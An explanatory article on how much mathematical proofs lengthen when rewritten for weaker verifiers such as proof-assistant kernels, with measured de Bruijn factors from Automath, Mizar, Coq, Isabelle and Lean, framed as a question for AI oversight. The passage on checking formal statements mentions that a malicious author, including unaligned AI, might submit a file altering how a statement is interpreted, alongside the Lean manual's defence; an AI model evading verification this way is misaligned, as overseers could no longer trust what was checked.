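# How much arguments lengthen when rewritten for a weaker verifier

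## Why an argument grows when its checker is weaker

An argument that convinces an expert often fails to convince a reader who knows less, because the expert fills in steps that the text leaves out. Adding those steps makes the text longer. Teachers add them when they explain a research result to students. Since the 1970s, mathematicians and computer scientists have added far more of them to proofs so that a computer program can check every inference.

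The same problem now arises in overseeing artificial intelligence, because an AI system may reach a conclusion by steps that the people responsible for it cannot follow. For example, in May 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, a blog post on formal methods and the oversight of AI, admits to not understanding the construction well enough to comment on the mathematics, and expects that informal review by experts will not keep pace with such arguments. If overseers still want to check the reasoning before they accept a conclusion, someone or something has to break it into steps small enough for them to follow. Whether this is practical depends partly on how much longer the argument becomes.

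The verifier, or checker, is the person or program that decides whether to accept an argument. A weaker verifier cannot follow the original argument and accepts only smaller or more explicit steps. Under explicit oversight, an overseer accepts a conclusion or an action only for reasons the overseer can check. The expansion ratio is the size of the rewritten argument divided by the size of the original. The ratio needs a unit because the same two texts can give different ratios in bytes, lines, pages or tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

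"Weak" here refers to the size of the steps a verifier accepts, and has little to do with how often it errs. A simple program that accepts only trivial steps is weaker than a professor of number theory who accepts very large ones, even though the professor occasionally accepts a wrong step and the program may almost never do so.

Suppose an argument has n steps, and the weaker verifier needs kᵢ small steps in place of step i. The rewritten argument then has k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ steps, and the expansion ratio, counted in steps, is the average of the kᵢ. A step that the verifier already accepts has kᵢ = 1 and adds no length. A single step with a kᵢ in the thousands can outweigh all the rest, so an argument may grow a great deal even if most of its steps need little or no expansion.

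### Proof assistants

A proof assistant, such as Lean, Isabelle or Mizar, is a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and which checks the proofs. Harrison's *Proof Style*, an essay on how users should communicate proofs to such programs, separates several meanings of "proof", three of which matter here. A textbook proof is typically a sketch in words and symbols that takes some knowledge for granted. A proof script is the formal text that a user gives the machine. It may also be a sketch in some sense, or even a program that tells the machine how to construct the proof. A proof object is the complete derivation in a particular formal system.

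Proof automation generates the proof object from the script a user writes. In Lean, users can write commands called tactics, which search for the small steps or carry out routine ones. According to the Lean reference manual, each tactic produces a term in the system's core theory, which the kernel then checks. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book on this part of the system, defines the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery required to construct the elements of Lean's logical language and check them. A faulty tactic may fail to produce a proof, but because the kernel checks its output, it cannot by itself get a false theorem accepted.

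Kernels can be very small. Wiedijk's *The Seventeen Provers of the World*, from about 2005, collects proofs of the same theorem by specialists in 17 systems. In it, Harrison puts the logical core of his system, HOL Light, at 433 lines of code.

A proof assistant thus combines a weak verifier, called the kernel, with automation that fills in steps for it. The kernel accepts only elementary inferences, but with the automation it can handle much larger steps, and people usually write for the two together. A few systems do without the automation. The user guide to a tool for Metamath, one of the simplest systems, says that Metamath proofs include every step, and that each step applies an axiom or a statement already proved. Most other systems let the author write a word such as "simp", "auto" or "blast" and leave the computer to find the steps again.

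### The square root of 2 at several levels of detail

The theorem in Wiedijk's collection is that the square root of 2 is irrational, meaning that no fraction of whole numbers equals it. Hardy and Wright's textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Numbers* proves it in a few lines. Suppose √2 is rational. Then there are whole numbers a and b, with no common factor, such that a² = 2b². Hence a² is even, so a is even and equals 2c for some whole number c. Then 4c² = 2b², so 2c² = b², and b is also even, which contradicts a and b having no common factor.

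Any mathematician would call this a complete proof, but Wiedijk remarks that for a computer it "does not have enough detail". The logician Henk Barendregt wrote a much more detailed version in ordinary language for the collection, and the proof assistants of the time could not check that either.

Wiedijk's *Ten Formal Proof Sketches* shows what detail the textbook proof leaves out. He first rewrites that proof as a formal proof sketch, a text in Mizar's language that follows the original almost phrase by phrase and leaves the gaps open. Mizar marks eight of the sketch's 14 lines with an error number because they contain inferences it cannot justify. The full proof, which Mizar accepts, takes 31 lines, an expansion ratio of about 2.2.

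The additional lines contain no new idea. Hardy and Wright go from "√2 is rational" to a² = 2b² in one clause. The full proof has to state that b is not zero and that √2 = a/b, derive that b² is not zero, square the fraction, rewrite (a/b)² as a²/b², and only then clear the denominator. Cancelling a 2 from 4c² = 2b², which a schoolchild would do at a glance, takes several lines in which 4 becomes 2·2 and the product is regrouped. The closing appeal to the common factor becomes a short argument: 2 divides a and b, so 2 divides their greatest common divisor, but that divisor is 1. Other steps hardly grow. Deducing that a is even from a² being even takes one reference to a theorem in Mizar's library of results that earlier users have formalized. The 31 lines contain 16 references to this library.

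The length of a formal proof can depend heavily on what the checker's library already contains. Andrzej Trybulec, the author of the Mizar language, contributed a separate proof that the square root of 2 is irrational to Wiedijk's collection. He added that one line would now be enough, because the library already contained the theorem for every prime number. Norman Megill proved the same result in Metamath with half a dozen lemmas on top of earlier ones, and counted over 2,000 lemmas going back to the axioms of set theory. One line, 31 lines and over 2,000 lemmas are therefore all valid sizes for a formal proof of this fact, and an expansion ratio means little without a statement of what the verifier already accepts as known.

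### Why the numbers come from mathematics

Measuring expansion requires an original text, a rewritten text with the same content, and a way to tell that the weaker verifier accepts the rewriting. Formalized mathematics can offer all three. In *The De Bruijn Factor*, Wiedijk notes that some people formalize by translating an existing text more or less faithfully, while others program the proof directly into the system, with no counterpart in natural language. Only the translations allow an objective measurement. The ratio in his title is named after N. G. de Bruijn, who began the Automath project and put the figure for very meticulous texts at "something like 10 or 20".

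Acceptance is also far clearer than it is with human readers. A referee may let a gap pass or ask for unnecessary detail, and two referees may disagree, whereas a kernel either accepts a proof object or rejects it. Acceptance shows that the rewritten text contained enough detail for that checker and its automation. The text may still be longer than necessary, since authors rarely look for the shortest version that would pass. Measured ratios are therefore better read as upper bounds on the expansion needed.

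Few kinds of reasoning outside mathematics are recorded in both an expert version and a fully spelled-out one. Medical opinions and engineering judgements seldom are, and no program checks whether a spelled-out version of them is complete. Figures from mathematics are the best available guide to these cases, but using them this way is an extrapolation.

### Length, labour and reading

The "cost" of a longer argument can mean the length of the rewritten text, the work of producing it, the work of checking it, or how much of it the verifier must read. Each of these can change without the others, and sometimes one rises while another falls.

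The length of an argument depends on its intended reader as well as its checker. *What does a formal proof look like?*, by the research group Trustworthy Systems, prints two Isabelle proofs that the square root of any prime is irrational. One takes 32 lines and lays out the reasoning for a human expert to follow. The other takes 20 lines and is little more than a list of commands. Isabelle accepts both, but the shorter one is much harder for a person to understand. The group defends it by saying that people sometimes want to know only what is proved, not how.

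The length of a text doesn't always reflect the work of producing it. Harrison calls proof size significant but "not a direct indicator" of how difficult a proof is to construct, and thinks that how well the script's structure matches that of the informal proof is probably at least as important. In his own HOL Light proof about √2, for example, the key lemma ends with a single command that calls an outside optimization program to find a certificate, which is data that HOL Light can use to verify the remaining inequalities itself. Finding the certificate requires a search, but the search appears in the script as only one word. Harrison also gives a version that avoids the outside program but is several lines longer.

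When a machine checks a proof, the effort is measured in computing time. Lean's community library, mathlib, has passed 1.6 million lines by Miranda's account, which is more than any person could audit. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes an independent checker for Lean that can verify the whole library, though it runs 20% to 50% slower than the original. A longer proof can also be faster to check. A short script that relies on automation makes the computer repeat the search every time it processes the script. Metamath's proofs are long because they are explicit, but around 2005 its verifier checked the construction of the real numbers, which includes thousands of lemmas, in a couple of seconds. Harrison accepts moderate inefficiency because computers keep getting faster, but he adds that mechanized reasoning stalls if a proof takes unreasonably long to process.

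A person may need to read only a tiny fraction of a formal proof. Wiedijk describes Thomas Hales's formal proof of the Jordan curve theorem, which is 75,242 lines long. The theorem says that a closed curve that does not cross itself divides the plane into exactly two connected parts. Its formal statement, including the special definitions needed to understand it, takes about thirty lines, and the other terms it uses come from HOL Light's standard library. Miranda bases a proposal for AI oversight on this difference in length, with a machine checking the long proof while a person checks that the short formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

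The task left to the human is small but not trivial. According to Wiedijk (2012), the only serious way mathematics verified with the best systems can still go wrong is that the definitions and statements do not mean what their author thinks. Trinity College Dublin's *Formal vs informal proof* calls such mismatches a frequent source of error. It reproduces a Metamath proof that there are infinitely many primes, and even the statement being proved is hard to find in it. A malicious author might also submit a file that changes how the system interprets the statement. For high-risk cases, including "unaligned AI", the Lean manual recommends writing the statement separately in a trusted environment, then running a tool called comparator to check the submitted proof against it.

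All of this assumes that a program can do the checking. When a person or a small language model checks steps written in ordinary language, a longer text usually means more to read and more work to check. The text can grow without a matching increase in reading and checking only if the verifier can safely skip most of it, as in debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge usually inspects only a few disputed steps.

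## The ratio measured in formalized mathematics

### De Bruijn's constant loss factor

De Bruijn conceived the Automath project in 1966 to write whole mathematical theories so precisely that a computer could check them by formal operations on the text alone. *A Survey of the Project Automath* (de Bruijn, 1980) calls the 10- or 20-fold lengthening in the project's translations the "loss factor". He thought it very important that this factor is constant: "it does not increase if we go further in the book".

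Whether the factor stays constant matters more than how large it is, because that determines how fast the formal text grows as the book gets longer. If every chapter grows by the same factor, the formal text's length is proportional to the book's. For a book of ten equal chapters, a constant factor of 20 gives a formal version as long as 200 of the original chapters. If the factor instead starts at 4 and doubles with each chapter, the formal version is as long as 4,092 original chapters, and the tenth chapter accounts for about half of that. Faster computers and better abbreviations can make up for a large constant factor, but not for long if the factor keeps doubling.

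The factor does not grow in later chapters, even though they depend on everything before them, because Automath lets a line introduce a name for a definition or a proved theorem. Later lines cite the name without repeating what it stands for, as in an ordinary book.

The project's largest test was Edmund Landau's *Grundlagen der Analysis*, a textbook that constructs the number systems from the natural to the complex numbers. In *Checking Landau's "Grundlagen" in the Automath System*, van Benthem Jutting (1979) describes translating the whole book and checks chapter by chapter whether the ratio stays constant. He divides the number of expressions the computer stored, including subexpressions, by a rough count of the German words.

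| Chapter of Landau's book | Stored expressions | German words | Expressions per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Natural numbers | 12,200 | 3,200 | 3.8 |
| 2. Fractions | 25,800 | 4,900 | 5.3 |
| 3. Cuts | 30,300 | 5,300 | 5.7 |
| 4. Real numbers | 35,000 | 5,500 | 6.4 |
| 5. Complex numbers | 60,500 | 11,000 | 5.5 |

The ratio rises by two thirds over the first four chapters, then falls in the fifth, which is by far the longest. Van Benthem Jutting suggests that chapter 4 is high because of its complicated definitions by cases, and that chapter 1 may be low because it contains no calculations. The ratio is at best roughly constant, but it shows no sign of compounding. It also depends on how the translator works. Van Benthem Jutting formalized chapter 4 twice, and the longer version, at about 42,000 expressions, would have given a ratio of 7.6.

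De Bruijn says the project picked Landau's book partly because the steps "do not get bigger towards the end". Many authors take larger steps as a book goes on, and a translation of such a book could show a rising ratio even if the formal language did not contribute to the rise. The Landau translation is therefore good evidence that citing earlier results keeps the growth from compounding, but weak evidence that the ratio stays constant for mathematics in general.

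### Apparent and intrinsic factors

De Bruijn did not say what unit his 10 or 20 referred to. Wiedijk gave the ratio an exact definition. Let T be the original text as a file in TeX, the language in which mathematicians typeset their work, and let F be the file with the formal version. Write |X| for the size of a file in bytes, and gz(X) for the file after compression with the standard program gzip. Then

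apparent de Bruijn factor = |F| / |T|

intrinsic de Bruijn factor = |gz(F)| / |gz(T)|

Wiedijk compresses the files because their raw size depends on trivial choices. TeX needs 15 characters, "\Leftrightarrow", for a double arrow that a proof assistant may write as "<=>". Indenting with spaces can take eight times as many characters as indenting with tabs, although the result looks the same on the screen. Long variable names also make a file larger. Compression removes most of this redundancy.

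For Landau's book, the TeX file takes 189 kilobytes and the Automath file takes 736, so the apparent factor is 736/189, or 3.9. After compression, the files take 42 and 155 kilobytes, so the intrinsic factor is 155/42, or 3.7.

Wiedijk was surprised that informal and formal texts compress about equally well, which would make the two factors roughly the same. That holds for Landau, but less well for the two Mizar translations in the same paper. The apparent factor is 4.6 and the intrinsic factor 3.1 for a section of a paper on finite topology, and they are 6.7 and 4.1 for four pages on continuous lattices. The Mizar files shrink more than their originals when compressed, which suggests that they contain more repetition. The intrinsic factor is the better guide to how much information the formalizer had to add, but the apparent factor is closer to the workload of a checker that has to read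 the whole file, including the repetitions.

De Bruijn also estimates that the coded version of the Landau translation may be 10 to 50 times as large as a direct encoding of Landau's own words and symbols. The same translation therefore has a ratio of under 4 in bytes of text, about 5.5 in expressions per word, and at least 10 in coded form.

### Wiedijk's collection of cases

Over the following years, Wiedijk collected more cases on a web page, which he last updated in 2012. In the table, HOL is the family of proof assistants that includes HOL Light, and Isar is Isabelle's language for readable proofs.

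| Original text | Length | System | Intrinsic factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (Landau) | whole book | Automath | 3.7 |
| Finite topology for image processing | section of a paper | Mizar | 3.1 |
| Continuous lattices | four pages | Mizar | 4.1 |
| Infinite series | three pages | HOL | 3.7 |
| General topology | one page | HOL | 3.7 |
| Algebra, from a book on computability | four pages | HOL | 4.1 |
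| Well-foundedness of the multiset order | one page | HOL | 1.3 |
| The same page | one page | Isabelle (Isar) | 1.1 |
| Topological analysis | one page | HOL | 8.8 |
| Additive number theory | one page | HOL | 0.44 |

Six of the ten ratios lie between 3.1 and 4.1, and the median is 3.7. These figures don't establish a general ratio for formalization, because apart from Landau's book the sample covers only about twenty pages of mathematics, and the highest ratio is 20 times the lowest.

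The agreement around 4 also reflects differences that happen to cancel. Automath was a low-level system, but Landau's text was so detailed that little needed adding. *Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations*, discussed below, remarks that one could cover Landau's material in a tenth of the space. Measured against a text that short, the same Automath file would have a factor nearer 37. Mizar allowed larger steps, but the finite topology paper left more out, and towards the end it just states that some facts "are easily derived". Wiedijk suggests that Mizar's extra power made up for the looser original.

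He suspected a more general pattern, in which people apparently choose texts whose difficulty suits their system, so that the factor comes out at around four. If he is right, the typical value reflects how much work formalizers will put up with. Most texts that would have grown fiftyfold are missing from the table because nobody started or finished translating them. The figures are also weak evidence about the effect of the verifier's strength, since only one text was formalized in two systems.

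Wiedijk nevertheless used the de Bruijn factor to estimate the work needed to build a standard library for a proof checker. *Estimating the Cost of a Standard Library for a Mathematical Proof Checker* takes 12 undergraduate subjects at 400 pages each and 3 kilobytes a page, multiplies by a factor of 4, and allows two and a half years of work per megabyte of formal text. The result is about 140 person-years. A factor of 10 would have made it 350. Wiedijk warns that the estimate may be too low, because textbooks take some hard results for granted. A book on complex variables may pass over the Jordan curve theorem in a few lines, but Mizar users had by then put about four person-years into proving it without finishing.

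The length of the informal text can be as uncertain as the length of the formal one. *A simplified framework for first-order languages and its formalization in Mizar* (2012) compares a Mizar development with 80 scanned pages of a logic textbook, including the exercises, examples and historical notes. One justification it gives for including them is that the ratio can compare what a machine needs to accept a statement with what a human needs, and these passages help the human. A stricter count would exclude them, which would raise the ratio.

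### The dispute of January 2018

Published estimates differ by far more than these choices can explain. One comes from a January 2018 discussion on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list about formalizing the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The logician Neil Tennant had formalized the familiar proof that √2 is irrational, supplying the missing details while keeping its structure. In *What is the current state of the research about proving FLT?*, Tennant (2018) wrote that the growth "looks to be two or three orders of magnitude" even for this simple result, and that he shuddered to think what it would be for Fermat's theorem.

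Three days later Frédéric Blanqui (2018) answered in the same thread that the factor for the odd-order theorem had been 4 or 5. This theorem says that every finite group with an odd number of elements is solvable, meaning roughly that it can be built up from commutative groups. The figure comes from *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem*, by Gonthier and colleagues (2013). Working in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq, they turned some 250 pages of mathematics in their two main sources into about 40,000 lines of formal proof, or 4 to 5 lines of code for each line of text.

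Tennant and Blanqui were counting different things. Tennant had in mind a natural deduction, which sets out each logical inference as a separate step and is close to what section 1 called a proof object. Blanqui was counting lines of proof script, which leave many steps for Coq to fill in and can cite a large library.

Dustin Wehr (2018), in *blow-up factor*, asked whether the small factors people often mention include proofs of lemmas that a paper would state without proving. Blanqui replied in *blow-up factor* (2018) that his did not. His factor counted only the files that correspond to the two source books, 20,953 lines for one and 19,741 for the other. The whole development has more than 150,000 lines, most of them preliminary theory. Dividing all of it by the same 250 pages would raise the factor to between 15 and 19.

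The two figures are compatible. Tennant's example grew only 2.2-fold in Wiedijk's Mizar version, which could rely on a library and some automation. De Bruijn's survey supports an estimate as large as Tennant's. He reports that an Automath text would be "hundreds of times longer" if its writer had to indicate every small application of the language's rules. Multiplied by Landau's factor of 3.7, that gives a total expansion of around a thousand or more.

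Metamath, whose proofs spell out every step but can cite a library, falls in between. *Formalization of the prime number theorem and Dirichlet's theorem* (2016) estimates intrinsic factors of 7.67 for the prime number theorem, from 37 pages of text, and 19.9 for Dirichlet's theorem, from 10 pages. Both estimates are rough because the TeX source of the originals was not available, and somewhat inflated because Metamath already stores its proofs in a compressed form that gzip cannot shrink much further. They are still well below Tennant's factors in the hundreds. Proofs written for a verifier without any automation evidently grow only moderately if they can cite earlier results and someone else has already built the library.

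A third participant, James Smith, objected to Tennant from the opposite direction. He said formalized proofs can be far simpler than the originals, and cited Thomas Hales's experience with the Kepler conjecture, a theorem about the densest packing of spheres. Wehr found it hard to justify crediting proof assistants with savings that came from new mathematical work. Wehr's objection matters for the ratio because a formalizer who first finds a better proof is no longer translating the original text.

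All of these counts leave out computation. Asked on the same mailing list two years earlier whether formal proofs grow exponentially, Lawrence Paulson, one of Isabelle's developers, had said that people generally regard the growth as tolerable. Chow (2016), in *Talk on Formal Verification*, replied that the informal proof of a major theorem may now include hundreds of hours of computing with commercial software. The important quantity is then how much longer the computation takes when every step must be formally verified, which a ratio of text lengths does not measure.

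### Later measurements

Formalizations in Isabelle alone have produced ratios from below 1 to about 25, so differences between proof assistants cannot explain most of the range. *Formalising Szemerédi's Regularity Lemma and Roth's Theorem on Arithmetic Progressions in Isabelle/HOL* (2022) reports a ratio of about 4 for each of two major theorems, each formalized from about six pages of lecture notes. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) gives 12 overall (12,400 lines of Isabelle for about 1,050 lines of text) and 8.4 for the core of the first incompleteness theorem alone. *Irrationality and Transcendence Criteria for Infinite Series in Isabelle/HOL* (2021) estimates 25, 21 and 13 for results from three papers.

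Most of these estimates count lines, which probably makes the growth look larger than it would in compressed bytes. A line of Isabelle may contain only "qed", while a printed line is usually full.

The terseness of the original has a much larger effect. For a theorem of Nash-Williams about infinite sets, *Formalising Ordinal Partition Relations Using Isabelle/HOL* (2020) reports an expansion factor of 20 or more, compared with the 3 to 6 it cites from Wiedijk and others. The textbook covers one lemma with a one-line remark about "immediate properties" and a simple construction, and the formal version of that line takes 190 lines. In the same chapter, the textbook proves the main case of the theorem in more detail, in 11 lines, and the formal proof takes 65, about six times as many.

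The lowest recent figure comes from a short proof. Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson (2026), in *A Formalisation of a Special Case of the Union-Closed Conjecture in Isabelle/HOL*, found that their compressed formal text was slightly smaller than the compressed paper it came from, a factor just below 1. They call a factor of 4 more typical and say that 10 is not unusual. Theirs was low because the theory of sums of sets that the proof relies on already existed in Isabelle, and because an automation tool called Sledgehammer worked well. They point out that the comparison is inexact. The paper includes a literature review and a bibliography, which lower the factor, while about 53 lines of the formal text prove things the paper leaves out, which raises it. The formal proof of the main theorem alone takes 100 lines and the original takes one page, so at 35 lines to the page the factor is roughly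 3 by lines, which is still low.

In *de Bruijn factor of Lean?* (Buzzard, Carneiro and colleagues, 2020), a discussion among Lean users, Bryan Gin-ge Chen compressed the Lean proof of the sensitivity theorem, which has a very short informal proof, and got a factor of 5.12. The factor fell to 3.42 after he removed the comments, which the checker ignores. Mario Carneiro advised against counting supporting lemmas unless the informal text also contains them, the same convention behind Blanqui's 4 or 5.

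The Lean figures from 2026 vary just as widely. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) reports that AI agents turned about 240 lines of mathematics in one chapter into about 650 lines of Lean, a factor of 2.7. The 240 lines come from a blueprint, an informal plan that guides a formalization and tends to be more explicit than a research paper. Individual results in the project grew more. A ten-line proof sketch became a 70-line file, and a four-line proof became 40 lines.

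*A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (2026) counts statements instead of text. The informal proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result about sets with small sums, has 17 labelled theorems, lemmas and similar statements. The Lean version has at least 910 declarations, which are the named definitions and statements that make up a Lean file. Including numbered formulas and definitions from the prose raises the informal count to about 100, which still leaves a ratio of about nine. The number of statements matters to anyone who has to judge whether the formal statements mean the same as the informal ones.

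The odd-order theorem now allows a rare comparison of two formalizations of the same source. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project to build large Lean theories from the mathematical literature, used the same two books as Gonthier's team. For the first book, it reports 203,328 lines of Lean for 140 pages, or about 1,452 lines a page. By Blanqui's figures, the Coq version of that book has 20,953 lines for 174 pages, or about 120 a page. The Lean text is nearly ten times as long as the Coq text and, if a the printed page has 35 to 40 lines, around 40 times as long as the book. Some of the difference between the two formalizations is probably due to what was counted, since the Lean figure appears to include supporting developments that the Coq team kept in separate libraries.

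*FormaTheoria* also provides evidence about de Bruijn's claim that the ratio is constant. On average, a page of the second book needed about 2.45 times as many lines of Lean as a page of the first. Across all 46 sections of the two books, a section's length in pages is almost unrelated to its amount of Lean code (correlation 0.12) when the count includes the parts of Lean's library that the section relies on. By that count, two one-page sections of the second book needed 5,034 and 103,572 lines.

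## Where the extra length comes from

### Satz 27, line by line

Theorem (Satz) 27 in Landau's book is that every non-empty set of natural numbers has a smallest member. For such a set N, Landau considers the set M of all numbers less than or equal to every member of N. One part of the proof is two sentences long. In the first, Landau writes that 1 belongs to M by Theorem 24, which is that no natural number is smaller than 1. In the second, he writes that not every number belongs to M, because for each y in N, y + 1 is greater than y and so lies outside M.

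Wiedijk prints this passage next to its Automath version, which takes ten lines. Two of them declare variables and assumptions, and the other eight, named t1 to t8, each prove something. A typical one is

`t4:=satz10g(pl(y,1),y,t3):not(lessis(pl(y,1),y))`

Here pl(y,1) means y + 1, and "lessis" means "less than or equal to". The line applies a version of Theorem 10 to the numbers y + 1 and y and to the earlier line t3, and names the result t4. The statement after the colon is what this proves, that y + 1 is not less than or equal to y.

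| Line | Content | In Landau's text? | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| declaration | Let n be a natural number | no | notation |
| t1 | If n is in N, then 1 ≤ n | no | citation made explicit (Theorem 24, applied to n) |
| t2 | 1 belongs to M | yes | unsaid logical step (n was arbitrary) |
| declaration | Suppose every number belongs to M, and let y be in N | partly | notation and a side condition |
| t3 | y + 1 > y | yes | citation made explicit (Theorem 18) |
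| t4 | y + 1 is not ≤ y | no | unsaid logical step (using Theorem 10) |
| t5 | "If y is in N, then y + 1 ≤ y" is false | no | unsaid logical step |
| t6 | y + 1 does not belong to M | yes | unsaid logical step |
| t7 | This contradicts the supposition | no | unsaid logical step |
| t8 | The contradiction holds outright, so not every number belongs to M | yes | side condition (N is not empty) |

Most of the new lines fill the gap between "y + 1 > y" and "y + 1 lies outside M". For y + 1 to belong to M, it would have to be true for every number x that if x is in N, then y + 1 ≤ x. Automath requires separate lines to establish that y + 1 ≤ y is false (t4), that the condition therefore fails when x is y (t5), and that one failure is enough to refute a statement about all x (t6). A reader takes these steps without noticing them. Line t8 instead uses the assumption that N has a member, because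 Landau's reason covers each y in N and would prove nothing if N were empty.

The Automath passage is 3.4 times as long as the German in printed characters (405 to 119), close to the apparent factor of 3.9 for the whole book. The declarations and the four lines that Landau did not write take 231 characters, about four fifths of the growth. The other four lines take 174, more than the entire German passage, largely because of repetition. The expression pl(y,1) occurs nine times, while Landau writes y + 1 twice. Each Automath line also lists every object to which a theorem is applied and then gives the resulting statement in full.

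### What later systems leave out

Newer proof assistants can work out much of this information. *A Machine-Checked Proof of the Odd Order Theorem* explains that a Coq user who multiplies two elements of a group does not have to specify which group's multiplication is meant, because Coq infers it from the elements' types. Well-chosen definitions can also remove side conditions. Textbooks define the quotient of a group G by a subgroup H only when H is "normal", and a formal text could end up repeating that condition in every lemma about quotients. Gonthier's team instead defined the quotient and similar constructions so that they always have a value.

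Automation fills in the logical steps that a proof leaves unstated. Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, gives an example from HOL Light's library, the theorem that the remainder of m on division by n is m exactly when n = 0 or m < n. (HOL Light defines the remainder on division by 0 to be m.) The whole proof is one command, MESON_TAC, with the names of four earlier theorems. The command searches for a way to combine them. If n is not 0, then by one of the theorems the remainder is less than n, so if the remainder equals m, then m < n. The other direction follows from two more. The search takes 164 small computations by HOL Light's count, and a tiny fraction of a second. Lines t4 to t7 of the Landau passage are steps of the same kind, and a tool like this would probably find them given only the names of the theorems.

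Mathematicians rarely mention the principle that two functions are equal if they agree on every input, but a HOL Light user has to tell the MESON_TAC tool to use it. MESON_TAC also cannot find long proofs, so users split them into small steps. As a beginner, Bernstein made each small step a separate theorem and copied the formulas from one to the next. Four pages of definitions, theorems and proofs became 2,150 lines, or 47 printed pages. For a later paper, a traditional proof of 13 pages became 9,951 lines, many of them generated by a short Python script.

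Bernstein calls such line counts "terribly misleading", since he wrote the 2,150 lines in part of a two-week period. In his experience, the ratio depends heavily on how much he copies and pastes.

Better automation sometimes shortens a proof that is already formal. Gonthier's team first formalized one argument from their second source book by hand, and later replaced that proof with a procedure that searches for the proof inside Coq. The new version is shorter, compiles twice as fast, and avoids some unnecessary steps in the book.

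### Background and argument

Lines t5 and t6 each cite a theorem of pure logic that Landau takes for granted. Van Benthem Jutting had to develop this logic in Automath before translating the book, and his account opens with a chapter on that preparation. He needed little other groundwork because Landau's book presupposes no mathematical theory, which was one of his reasons for choosing it.

Most mathematical texts presuppose a great deal. It therefore helps to split the length of a formalization into two parts:

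formal length = F + rN

N is the length of the original text, r is the expansion ratio for the argument itself, and F is the length of the background missing from the library that has to be formalized first. The total length is rN + F, so the overall ratio is r + F/N. If m texts of length N rely on the same background, the overall ratio is r + F/(mN).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each original proof has 1,000 lines, that r is 4, and that the missing background takes 50,000 lines.

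| Proofs sharing the background | Total formal lines | Overall ratio | Share taken by F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54,000 | 54 | 93% |
| 10 | 90,000 | 9 | 56% |
| 100 | 450,000 | 4.5 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 4,050,000 | 4.05 | 1% |

The first proof seems to grow 54-fold, although its own argument grows only fourfold. The table assumes that later proofs need no new background. If each one needs 1,000 lines of new background, the ratio approaches 5 instead of 4. An overseer who checks many arguments from one field therefore needs most of the background only once, while an overseer with a single argument from an unfamiliar field needs all of it for that argument.

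The formula also explains why two accurate measurements of a theorem's proof can differ so much. Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues point out in *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs* that a simple corollary seems to have a trivial proof even if it depends on some large result. To capture this dependence, they count the lines of every lemma the proof relies on, directly or indirectly. Each theorem's size then includes all the formalized background it uses, so adding up the sizes of many theorems would count the same lines many times.

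### The odd-order theorem

For the odd-order theorem, rN is the roughly 40,000 lines of Coq that correspond to the two source books, and F is most of the remaining 110,000 lines. Gonthier's team puts the preliminary theories at almost 80% of the total length, although the rounded line counts give about 73%. The whole development has about 4,000 definitions and 13,000 theorems.

The source books assume that readers already know most of this material: basic finite group theory, linear algebra, and Galois theory, which connects groups with the roots of polynomials. The second book also uses complex numbers. Gonthier's team constructed the ones it needed from the rational numbers, and later reworked the construction to avoid using the real numbers as an intermediate step. The team said that getting these libraries right was the most time-consuming part of the six-year project.

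Gonthier (2017) calls the result "comparable in size and abstraction level" to the version in the books, which runs to about 250 pages. The size comparison is generous, since 40,000 lines at 50 lines to a page fill 800 pages, about three times as many as the books. The complete development would fill 3,000 pages, so most of the growth is in the libraries.

It can be hard to tell where the background ends. Reservoir's *odd-order* (2026), an entry in Lean's package index, describes a Lean proof of the theorem that is separate from the FormaTheoria version. Most of the code is finite group theory missing from mathlib. After proving the theorem, the project went on to formalize its three main textbooks in full, and some of their citations required a lot of code. An appendix to one textbook restates a classification and cites a 1963 paper by Graham Higman for the proof, which took about 65,000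 lines to formalize. The textbooks also cite a theorem that none of them proves completely, and the missing case needed about 29,000 lines of theory from another book. A one-line citation can therefore add more to F than the 40,000 lines the Coq team wrote for the entire argument. The project now has about 841,000 lines, but they cover so much other material that the total doesn't measure the length of the odd-order theorem alone.

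Missing background also affects which proofs people formalize. Bernstein produced computer-checked proofs for four papers, spending a few weeks on each. He has none for two others, and he estimates that extending a library to cover the background they need would take a few months for each. Published ratios therefore probably underrepresent subjects with a large F.

### A proof shorter than its paper

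By contrast, Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson's formal text was slightly smaller than the original paper after compression. The union-closed conjecture concerns finite families of sets in which the union of any two members is also a member. It states that some element lies in at least half of the sets, unless the family contains only the empty set. In 2021, Aaronson, Ellis and Leader proved a special case, in which a non-empty subset R of a finite commutative group G is shifted by each element of G, and the family consists of all possible unions of the shifted copies. The paper's one-page proof shows that these sets contain, on average, at least half of the elements of G.

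The paper does not explain how the conjecture follows for this family. The missing argument starts from the fact that adding up the sizes of all the sets gives the same total as adding up, for each element, the number of sets that contain it. If the average set contains at least half of the elements, then the average element lies in at least half of the sets, so at least one element does. A mathematician would need only a hint to fill this in, but the Isabelle version takes about 28 lines to prove that the two totals are equal and about 25 to draw the conclusion. These 53 lines are 22% of the formalization's 240, while the proof of the paper's main theorem takes 100.

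Koutsoukou-Argyraki and Paulson give two explanations for the low total, and each corresponds to one part of the formula. The existing library kept F close to zero. The proof works with sumsets, which contain every sum of an element of one set and an element of another. They had already developed the theory of sumsets for an earlier formalization of the Plünnecke–Ruzsa inequality, and that formalization relied on someone else's work on algebra. Isabelle proofs of several other theorems also build on sumset theory, so the effort of formalizing the background was spread across several results.

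Strong automation, helped by Sledgehammer, lowered r. A key fact in the proof is that applying two operations on sets in turn returns the original set. Isabelle proves it from the definitions with a single command. Another step, which the two describe as a fairly straightforward calculation, still needed a chain of equivalences and then a separate proof for each direction. Nobody has formalized the same page without the library or without the automation, so this case doesn't show which saved more.

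### Proofs, statements and definitions

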